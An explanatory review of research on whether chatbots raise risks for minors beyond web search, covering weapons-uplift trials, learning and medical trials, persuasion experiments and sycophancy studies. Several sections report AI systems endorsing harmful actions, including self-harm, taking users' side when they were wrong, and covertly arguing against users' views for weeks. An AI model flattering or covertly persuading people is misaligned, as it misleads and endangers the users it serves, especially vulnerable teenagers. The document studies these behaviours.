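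The study used a strict standard and a correction for multiple comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks, so it does not show that the model was harmless for the other three types of weapon. But the design may also have overstated how much the model helped. No team spent a second day revising its plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day. The scores were also experts' predictions, since nobody could ethically carry out the plans.

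The researchers first tested a pre-release version of the model. After Amazon retrained it and changed its filters, they repeated the tests, and the model no longer met the standard for any type of weapon. An uplift result therefore describes a model with a particular set of safeguards, which a company can change.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing unlike figures. If accuracy without a chatbot is 5%, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a success rate roughly 2.4 times as high with one. The high end of the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate is 2.62 times. The two studies are therefore both consistent with an effect of around two and a half times, although their central estimates are far apart.

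Most of the remaining gap probably exists because someone can write correct instructions for a procedure without having the steady hand or trained eye to carry it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn such skills better by watching than by reading, which fits the high ratings for YouTube. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes analysis on a computer from work in a laboratory.

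The difficulty of the tasks also affects whether a study can detect a benefit. Only nine of Active Site's 153 participants finished the core tasks, and when nearly everyone fails, it is hard to tell whether a tool helped. Zhang and colleagues' problems were hard too, but they had many separate answers to score, including partly correct ones, which made a difference easier to detect.

Both studies used the leading models of mid-2025, in several cases the same ones, so the age of the models can't explain this disagreement. Older models may explain why the 2024 trials found a smaller effect than the later computer-based trials.

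People also varied in how well they used the tools. On one of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets, the best model scored 49% working alone, while novices who could consult the models scored 25%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, and participants who used the chatbots more did not do measurably better on the one task where the researchers could check this. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, thinks such trials may underestimate the risk because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models.

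### Trials of newer models

Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and it is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. More recent evidence comes mostly from *system cards*, documents in which companies describe how they tested a model before release.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Twelve had the model and six had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but none produced a complete set of instructions. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Users of Mythos Preview made 4.3 of them on average. Users of two older models made more, averaging 6.6 with Claude Opus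 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that seven chemists with the model showed significant uplift over three with only the internet. Because the comparison group was so small, the finding depends heavily on who was in it. In a separate exercise, Anthropic had five teams use the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

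Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, states that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they could not find anywhere else. For tasks of that kind, the company rejects the first premise of the "already online" argument. Its published trials show a weaker effect, with better plans but no workable ones. Still, the measured benefit has kept growing since 2024, and Active Site's null result is a poor guide to what a current model could do for a novice.

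It is less clear whether people who know less gain more. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may get this impression because they can't spot errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 supports the expert's caution. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors into their plans.

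According to the same document, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, where a weaker model is unlikely to change the assessment. But teenagers use many less advanced models, some of which may have weaker safeguards.

### What carries over to minors?

The critique *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study if the concern is a global catastrophe, because chatbots will make experts dangerous first. Novices are the right people to study for risks to minors, but the tasks tested so far require training, and a child needs none to copy a stunt, stop eating or drink too much. If researchers could run an uplift trial on an act that easy, nearly everyone in both groups could do it, so the measured uplift would be close to zero.

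The chatbot might still have changed how many participants wanted to attempt the task. An uplift trial can't detect this, because the researchers instruct every participant to attempt it. The chance that a minor comes to harm depends on the chance that they act and the chance that the act seriously hurts someone. Uplift trials measure something close to the second. The table uses invented figures, with the same totals as the earlier example in which harm followed 1% of searches and 1.5% of chatbot answers.

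| | Share who act | Chance of serious harm if they act | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a web search | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| After a chatbot answer that only makes the act more effective | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |
| After a chatbot answer that only makes acting more likely | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

The added harm is the same in the last two rows, but an uplift trial would detect only the first of them. Even for biological weapons, harm doesn't rise in proportion to ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares specialists' predictions with Active Site's result. Forecasters in the study also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

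The trials are also too small to detect the effects that matter for minors. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of a worrying one, and Active Site's interval excludes a gain that large. But a far smaller increase would matter for a risk spread across millions of teenagers. Researchers would need roughly 7,700 minors in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% risk from a 1.5% risk, and no ethics committee would approve a trial that waited for minors to be harmed.

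Some of the trials' secondary results, such as speed, could matter more for minors than the main results. Getting through a task six days sooner made little difference to whether Active Site's participants finished within eight weeks. Research on packs of painkillers suggests that even a small obstacle can matter when someone acts on impulse, but none of these trials measured delays of a few minutes.

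In Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbot users were more confident in their answers than the internet group at every stage. Their confidence was partly justified, because they were right more often. But even when they reported complete certainty, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally certain people without a chatbot. A teenager who feels that sure of an answer may see no reason to check it or ask an adult.

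In these trials, a chatbot's errors are also reassuring, because bad advice makes a would-be attacker's plan more likely to fail. But bad advice about a drug may injure a 15-year-old who follows it. A chatbot could therefore provide little uplift by the standards of these trials and still be dangerous to the person asking.

The comparison groups also had fewer sources of help than a teenager would. Most American children use the AI summaries that search engines now show, but Active Site blocked these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues had their internet group avoid them. Active Site's participants also couldn't message a friend or post a question on a forum, as many teenagers would. Both restrictions probably made the baseline weaker than a teenager's, and so made chatbots look more useful. The trials also tended to use models with some safeguards switched off to test the worst case, while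 a teenager often gets a refusal or a warning.

A 12-year-old is probably worse at searching than an undergraduate. If a chatbot helps mainly by finding and combining scattered material, someone who doesn't know what to search for has the most to gain. Trials in which ordinary people ask a chatbot health or political questions are closer to a teenager's everyday use, but they test what people understand and believe more than what they can do.

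Requests for help with planning violence most closely match the trials. An attack can involve several steps, and a person who lacks knowledge or foresight can fail at any of them. The lone attackers in Gupta and colleagues' scenarios are somewhat like the 13-year-old boys whom CCDH's testers invented, and both studies tested whether a model would help with a plan. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that chatbots add nothing to such plans just because maps and facts about weapons are online. Requests for help making something that takes technical skill, such as a drug or a weapon, are similar.

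Even this evidence is only a loose match, because Gupta and colleagues' scenarios involved specialised weapons and the clearest gain they found was in the scientific quality of the plans. An attack on a school typically depends much less on science, so their experts' scores for practical planning are more relevant. The model came close to the standard on those scores for only one type of weapon.

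Questions about self-harm, extreme dieting and stunts least resemble what the trials tested, and questions about drugs fall in between. Taking a drug needs little skill, but what a teenager knows about it can increase or reduce the harm.

Researchers could study some of the missing effects without putting anyone in danger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *proxy tasks*, safe activities that require the same abilities as the dangerous ones. For example, researchers could offer teenagers a harmless but slightly daunting activity. Half would read about it through a search engine, half would ask a chatbot, and all of them would then choose whether to try it. The researchers would record how many went ahead, how soon, and how sure they were of what they had read. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on a proxy task don't always predict what people do in real life, and a teenager in distress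 may behave differently from a volunteer in a trial. But the trial would measure the decision to act, which participants in the weapons trials don't get to make.

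## Do people learn and judge differently when a chatbot gives them the facts?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine and asked them to look into harmless subjects such as gardening, medical symptoms and school uniforms. Nearly all the participants were adults, but one trial took place in secondary schools.

### The same facts in a different form

The marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the largest set of trials, seven experiments with 10,462 people, described in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In one, 1,104 people read up on planting a vegetable garden with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for a hypothetical friend. Across the experiments, people who learned from chatbot-style summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things, according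 to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026). They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original.

A comparison between ChatGPT and Google can't show why this happened, because ChatGPT might have supplied fewer or worse facts. Melumad and Yun therefore ran a version with 1,979 people in which everyone typed a single query and received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Those who got the summary still had shallower knowledge afterward.

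When people are randomly assigned to get the same facts in different forms, a consistent difference in the results must come from the form. The effect of form is the *c* − *s* in the equation for added harm, and the "already online" argument depends on it being zero. The experiment tested learning about gardens, not harm, but it is evidence against the idea that form makes no difference.

The experiment allowed only one query, so nobody could ask a follow-up question or get an answer fitted to their own garden. Its result therefore mostly concerns synthesis, which is only part of conversational delivery. The people who saw links also chose which pages to open, so they may have read different facts from the other group, even though the same facts were available to both.

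Another experiment kept the platform constant as well. Everyone used Google to learn about healthier living, but some read the ordinary results and others read an AI Overview. The pattern was the same. That result may be the most relevant to children, who use these summaries more than chatbots.

Melumad and Yun also asked 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research to judge the written advice. The judges found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and they were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025)).

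In these experiments, "shallower" means that people thought they had learned less and wrote shorter, less original text that was rated lower in quality. The participants did not take a test, so someone who learned the three most important facts about vegetables and wrote them down briefly might have been counted as shallow. They were also paid to take part, often writing for an imaginary friend, and had little reason to try hard. Later experiments on topics that mattered more to the participants had similar results. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had earlier found that students made less mental effort with a language model than with a search engine, but inquired in less depth.

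### Secondary-school pupils

*Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles* (Frazier, Damevski and Pollock, 2026) is one of the few comparisons conducted with minors. In May 2023, 45 pupils aged 14 to 17 at three American schools took part during a computer science lesson. They had up to 15 minutes to compare two methods of finding an item in a list, and up to 15 minutes to explain how to share reusable code with friends.

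Every pupil did one of the tasks with Aida, a chatbot the researchers had built for the course. Aida gave prepared answers and, like a tutor, replied to many questions with another question. For the other task, 22 pupils used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 23 used Google. The pupils wrote up their findings, and a researcher checked their answers against a list of points a full answer should contain.

| | ChatGPT | Google | Aida |
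|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (share of the expected points that the answer included) | 48% | 38% | 33% |
| Accuracy (share of the included points that were correct) | 82% | 78% | 86% |
| Average time | 5.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Exploration (messages sent or pages visited) | 2.9 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The pupils who used ChatGPT wrote the most complete answers, but their lead over the Google group is less certain than the paper reports. Frazier and colleagues call it significant based on a test that compared all three tools at once. Their figures for ChatGPT and Google alone suggest that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. They also describe the Google group as significantly faster, but the difference was only about 18 seconds, and the same figures don't show that it was more than chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tools.

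The difference in exploration is much clearer. Pupils with Google took more than twice as many steps as pupils with ChatGPT, though the steps are not quite equivalent because the researchers counted messages for ChatGPT and pages, including search results, for Google. Pupils with ChatGPT typically sent about three messages, and they spent about as long on the task as pupils who looked through several websites.

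The pupils' answers are an imperfect measure of what they learned. Some pupils pasted the whole task into a chatbot, and some handed in a chatbot's words as their own, so ChatGPT's own writing may explain part of why the answers produced with it were more complete. The researchers did not test the pupils' knowledge before and after the task, because the pupils' teachers had probably covered the topics already.

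Some of the pupils who used Google found it hard to decide which websites to believe, while only one pupil questioned ChatGPT's credibility. Frazier and colleagues point out that schools often teach pupils to check websites but rarely chatbots. Many pupils also had trouble understanding the pages they found, and one complained that websites offered "just the one explanation they have for everyone".

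Twenty of the 45 pupils named ChatGPT as the easiest tool, although only 22 had used it. The pupils also liked that it asked no clarifying questions in any session, because many found Aida's questions tiresome. A chatbot that asks teenagers why they want to know something might be safer but less popular.

### Asking about symptoms

The best evidence on health decisions comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three of the four groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth was an unusually realistic baseline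 because its members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, a little under half of the other group's were.

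The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly. In a plain summary of the trial, the Oxford team says that people are better off not using chatbots. The results support this claim for working out what is wrong, but not for deciding whether to get help.

The chatbots' knowledge often didn't make it into people's answers, for two reasons. First, people often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the relevant information. Second, the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, depending on the model, but many people left it out of their answer, perhaps because the chatbots had usually mentioned wrong conditions too. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described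 the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real people's results. SAFE-Teen and several other chatbot safety evaluations rely on simulated teenagers, so their failure rates may not accurately reflect how often chatbots fail with real teenagers, who might leave out more information or misunderstand the reply.

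The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and current ones have more knowledge and produce better questions. But the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem.

### Political facts and familiar debates

People learned political facts about equally well from chatbots and search engines. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 2,858 British residents, mostly for the UK AI Security Institute, and reported them in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. In the main comparison, 584 people used a chatbot and 563 used a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after the research, they rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

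Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, to nearly the same extent with either tool. The effect of research was 0.26 in the researchers' statistical model, and the tools differed by 0.02, below the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance for a negligible difference. However, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool could still have a modest advantage. In a separate trial, people learned just as much from a chatbot instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic as from an ordinary one.

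In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) report a similar result for matters of opinion. They asked 194 adults to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or making students wear uniforms, then research it with a chatbot or a search engine and list arguments again. Chatbot users added 2.8 new arguments on average and search users 2.6, and the two groups explained their own opinions about equally well. The trial was too small to detect a slight difference, and most people already know the arguments about school uniforms, which left little to learn.

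These results need not contradict Melumad and Yun's. Someone might pick up as many facts from a chatbot as from a search but think about them less, and so write thinner advice. Melumad and Yun's experiments were also large enough to detect differences that a trial of 194 people would miss. The subject probably matters too, because the right answer to a medical question, unlike the truth of a political statement, depends on details about the user, who may not think to mention them.

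### Eight days of questions about food

In *Learning by Chatting?*, a small experiment on a subject much closer to a risky one, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. Participants used either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off, and kept a diary of how they learned. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9.

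That gap is weak evidence. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished. The reported P value of 0.069 seems to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the direction the researchers expected. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.14. ChatGPT users did much worse on two questions, one about reading a nutrition label (57% correct, compared with 95%) and one about sources of protein (21% compared with 57%). But the researchers tested nine questions separately, so part of these differences could be chance.

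The diaries are more revealing than the scores. ChatGPT users began with a narrow question, often about themselves, in 33% of their 98 entries, compared with 4% of Google users' 140 entries. They never described judging a source's credibility, while Google users did so in 31% of entries. ChatGPT users also got something ready to use, such as a meal plan or a shopping list, in 47% of entries, compared with 6% for Google users.

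ChatGPT often supplied these plans when people had asked for something else. One participant asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain, and ChatGPT replied with a meal plan and offered to write a shopping list. It also answered a general question from the same participant with a personal guide, because it had saved details from the day before.

The diaries also hint at how often people accept a chatbot's offers, which persona tests can't measure. Only 4% of the ChatGPT entries described following up a suggestion from the software, about the same as the 5% of Google entries. Some people found the offers distracting and turned them down. But participants may not have recorded every offer they accepted, and a teenager fixated on her weight may find it harder to decline a diet plan than an adult with a general interest in nutrition.

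### Who checks the answer?

People can check a chatbot's answer with a search engine, so a wrong answer need not mislead them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people would check. They asked 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and showed a chatbot's answer beside each one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could look at any other source, and browser software recorded the pages they opened.

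Many people accepted wrong answers even though they could have checked them. Whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer, with some people checking everything and others trusting the chatbot throughout. People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its style was warm. Those who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so this may reflect the kind of person who consults a second AI tool. The stakes were also low, at ten pence a question.

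Putting links in the answer doesn't seem to change this much. In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about a quarter clicked on a link (Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*).

Checking a claim on the web can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who looked up a false news story online became more likely to believe it. When we compare chatbots with web search, we therefore shouldn't assume that a teenager searching the web would carefully compare sources and reach the right answer. They may hurry and open the first page that seems to confirm what they already think.

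### What this could mean for risky information

None of these trials involved dangerous information, so what follows is inference. The trials most consistently found that chatbot users look at fewer sources. A teenager asking about an extreme diet could therefore miss warnings. In Ofcom's study of search engines, ordinary search terms led mostly to prevention pages and irrelevant ones, so a girl who opened several results might well have come across an eating-disorder charity. A chatbot can include a warning in its answer, but if it doesn't, she is less likely to find one elsewhere. However, a girl who searches with coded terms would probably be better off seeing fewer pages.

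The trials give less support to the idea that chatbots lead to quicker action. Chatbot users finished their research about two minutes sooner in the political trial but took two and a half minutes longer in the trial on debated topics, and the school pupils took about the same time with either tool. None of the trials recorded how soon people acted on what they had learned. Finding information is only part of that delay, because someone who has read about the principles of nutrition still has to make a meal plan, a step that a finished plan removes.

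If chatbot users understand less, the effect on harm depends on what they are trying to do. Melumad and Yun suggest that chatbots may be less useful than search for learning how to do things. Poorer understanding, like a chatbot's errors, might spoil a plan for violence but endanger a teenager who has decided to take a drug, especially if he feels safe because he knows little about the dangers. People who feel less invested in what they have learned may also be less inclined to act on it, though nobody has tested this with a chatbot.

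The Oxford results also suggest that when a teenager has been hurt or has taken something, whether a chatbot tells him to get help may depend on a detail he is embarrassed to mention. A search engine has the same weakness, and the adults in the trial chose the right course of action about equally often with and without a chatbot. A chatbot could do better than a search engine if it asked about the missing detail.

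Chatbots can also correct dangerous beliefs. In the political trials, belief in false statements fell about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. In an MIT Media Lab study, people judged news stories more accurately after discussing them with a chatbot, at least while they had its help. A boy who thinks a pill must be safe because doctors prescribe it might never search for evidence against that belief, but he might mention it to a chatbot, which could explain why he is wrong. If the chatbot agreed with him, though, his trust in it would reinforce the mistake.

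### Why no trial has tested this directly

No trial has given minors dangerous information through a chatbot or a search engine and compared what they did with it. Research ethics forbids such a trial because researchers would have to give children material they believed might lead to injury, and the children would gain nothing from taking part. Consent would not solve the problem, because a 13-year-old may not be able to weigh the risk and a parent has no good reason to accept it for her. Even for a computer science lesson, Frazier and colleagues needed consent from both pupils and parents, and only 45 of the 120 pupils in the classes took part.

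Safeguards would make the trial safer but less informative. Researchers would have to exclude the teenagers most at risk, as Mittal and colleagues screened out adults who might be uncomfortable looking up nutrition. They would also have to step in as soon as a participant seemed to be in danger. The results would then come from fairly healthy teenagers under close supervision, while the concern is mostly about unhappy teenagers who are alone.

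A trial that adds protection is easier to justify. A company could keep its normal safeguards for all teenage users and randomly give some of them an extra one, such as a question about why they want the information. It could then compare how many in each group went on to ask for something more dangerous and how many opened a link to a crisis line. This would show whether the extra safeguard worked, but not whether the teenagers would have been safer with a search engine.

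## Does conversation persuade more than a page with the same content?

A teenager can understand a dangerous idea and still decide against it. Learning trials test what people know after using a chatbot, whereas persuasion experiments measure how much it changes their views. A few persuasion experiments also record what people do next. Most concern politics or public causes, and the large ones recruited only adults.

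### A short message against a conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, part of a series of experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after an AI model tried to persuade them. Some had a conversation with the model, while others read a 200-word message that the same model had written.

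GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The 41% doesn't quite match the point estimates, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the advantage is clear either way. Even so, a message that takes about a minute to read had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

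Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. Neither talking with the AI nor receiving a message tailored to their characteristics persuaded people much more than a single generic message did. Their study was smaller, so it could more easily have missed a gain of about three points.

Conversation does better when compared with material that people would meet in ordinary life. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven chatbots with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants, and found the chatbots more persuasive. But chatbots and advertisements also make different arguments, so this comparison can't separate the effect of conversation from that of content.

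### Time, facts and give-and-take

The 200-word message didn't have the same content as the conversation. People who talked to the chatbot spent far longer on the subject and probably saw more facts. Across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of checkable claims the chatbot made explained 44% of the variation in its persuasiveness, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. At that rate, it would take about ten extra claims to explain GPT-4o's advantage in conversation over the message, but the average conversation in the study contained fewer than six claims. GPT-4o may well have made more claims than average, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that extra facts don't explain the whole gap.

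A later experiment tested chatbots that made fewer factual claims over the same number of conversational turns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to research their topics and could win cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with replies of around 50 words instead of nearly 300. The conversations had as many turns as before, but the AI made about 12 claims in each instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. With these limits, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it.

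*Just the Facts* comes closest to isolating which features of a conversation make it persuasive. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot then argued against the theory. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
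|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| Model tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant knows the model will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| Model must not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did little. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so warmth or a neutral manner could still contribute a smaller amount. Halving the length of the replies still left about 18 factual claims per conversation, which may be why it did not visibly weaken the effect, while the much tighter limit in the contest with debaters did.

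In the second experiment, with 903 people, some participants received, instead of a conversation, a single message responding to the reasons they had given. The message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%, so it's possible that the conversation added nothing. Together with the political experiments, this suggests that give-and-take accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the persuasive effect. That share includes any effect of the extra time and facts.

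That share is fairly small, and it supports the "already online" argument only if the page a teenager would have found is as well argued as the chatbot's messages. In these experiments, a model wrote the single message too. A search engine might find a good page about a conspiracy theory, but not one that addresses a particular reader's reasons one by one.

It is harder to say how much that sort of tailoring matters, because every version in *Just the Facts* kept it. In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons, and sometimes details such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5. The models without this information could still respond to what people said during the conversation, so the small gain reflects the value of knowing about someone in advance more than the value of answering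 them. There may also be little to tailor in politics, since a fact about taxes is the same for everyone, while advice on dieting depends on the reader's body.

People may also argue less with a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, though some participants believed a person did. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. But Costello and colleagues cite an experiment on conspiracy theories in which people changed their minds about as much when they believed they were talking to a human expert.

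### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments paid people to engage with an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

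Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in experiments have not shown up in real campaigns.

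This is good evidence that small nudges in a chatbot's answers don't inevitably add up to a large change of mind, but it is less reassuring about a teenager in distress. Most adults probably don't bring up economic policy with a chatbot often, while a girl who thinks constantly about her weight may raise it every evening. She chooses the subject and keeps the conversation going, so the lack of attention that protects adults from political persuasion may not protect her.

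In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the researchers had not instructed the AI to persuade them.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra audited chatbots' replies to everyday requests for advice, looking for persuasion. They took questions from four Reddit forums, had language models play the users, and had another model label the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, and appeals to logic in 69%. In mental health conversations, the chatbots used more emotional support, and 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall.

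The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques is so broad that giving a reason for a piece of advice counts as persuasion, and 63% of the human comments on the same questions also used at least one. The audit didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Encouragement can also help or harm, since a chatbot might encourage a teenager to call a doctor or to continue a fast. The useful finding is that chatbots argue less and reassure more when the subject is mental health.

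### Telling users that they are right

For a teenager in distress, a chatbot's agreement may be more dangerous than its arguments. The main evidence on this kind of sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

They first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people, and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also reported that, on average, the models endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including self-harm.

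The 47% counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model seems to have taken a clear side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. That is still a lot for statements of this kind, and a reply that offers practical suggestions without objecting can also come across as approval.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read an agreeable or a more critical reply to an invented quarrel. In another, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot then rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Both effects were larger in the experiment with invented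 quarrels.

Participants nonetheless rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So the teenagers whom a chatbot serves worst may be the ones who come back most often. Companies also have a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. The agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be how it made people less willing to apologise. The effect did not require a humanlike style, so making a chatbot sound more like a machine would probably not prevent it.

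Both groups in the live experiment used a chatbot, so it measured the effect of the chatbot's agreement, not the effect of chatbots in general. Unlike a web page, a friend or people on a forum can also take someone's side in a quarrel, so even a sycophantic chatbot might be better than some of the alternatives.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that the effect has limits. Researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could make them more confident.

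The two results may differ because of how sure people were to begin with. Someone with a settled view on immigration can't become much surer by hearing it again, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous quarrels that left room for people to change their minds. If so, validation matters most to people who are undecided. Many teenagers who are thinking about hurting themselves could be undecided, but nobody has tested whether this holds for them.

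Sycophancy can also leave users' mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one corrected or at least weakened more of their false beliefs.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9% of them, including concern that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued its support. The people in these discussions had already noticed the sycophancy, but a 13-year-old may not notice it.

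### How far do children trust chatbots?

Half of teenagers trust generative AI, according to a 2025 Common Sense Media survey cited in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026). The survey was about AI companions, so the figure may not describe trust in a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", which implies that these teenagers have some trust in it, or at least that they have no one better to talk to.

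Neither figure shows whether minors trust chatbots more than web pages, and there seems to be no published study in which minors are asked about the same information in both forms. The closest evidence comes from the computer science lesson in which pupils questioned websites more often than ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's finding about 13- and 14-year-olds suggests that younger teenagers may be the most trusting.

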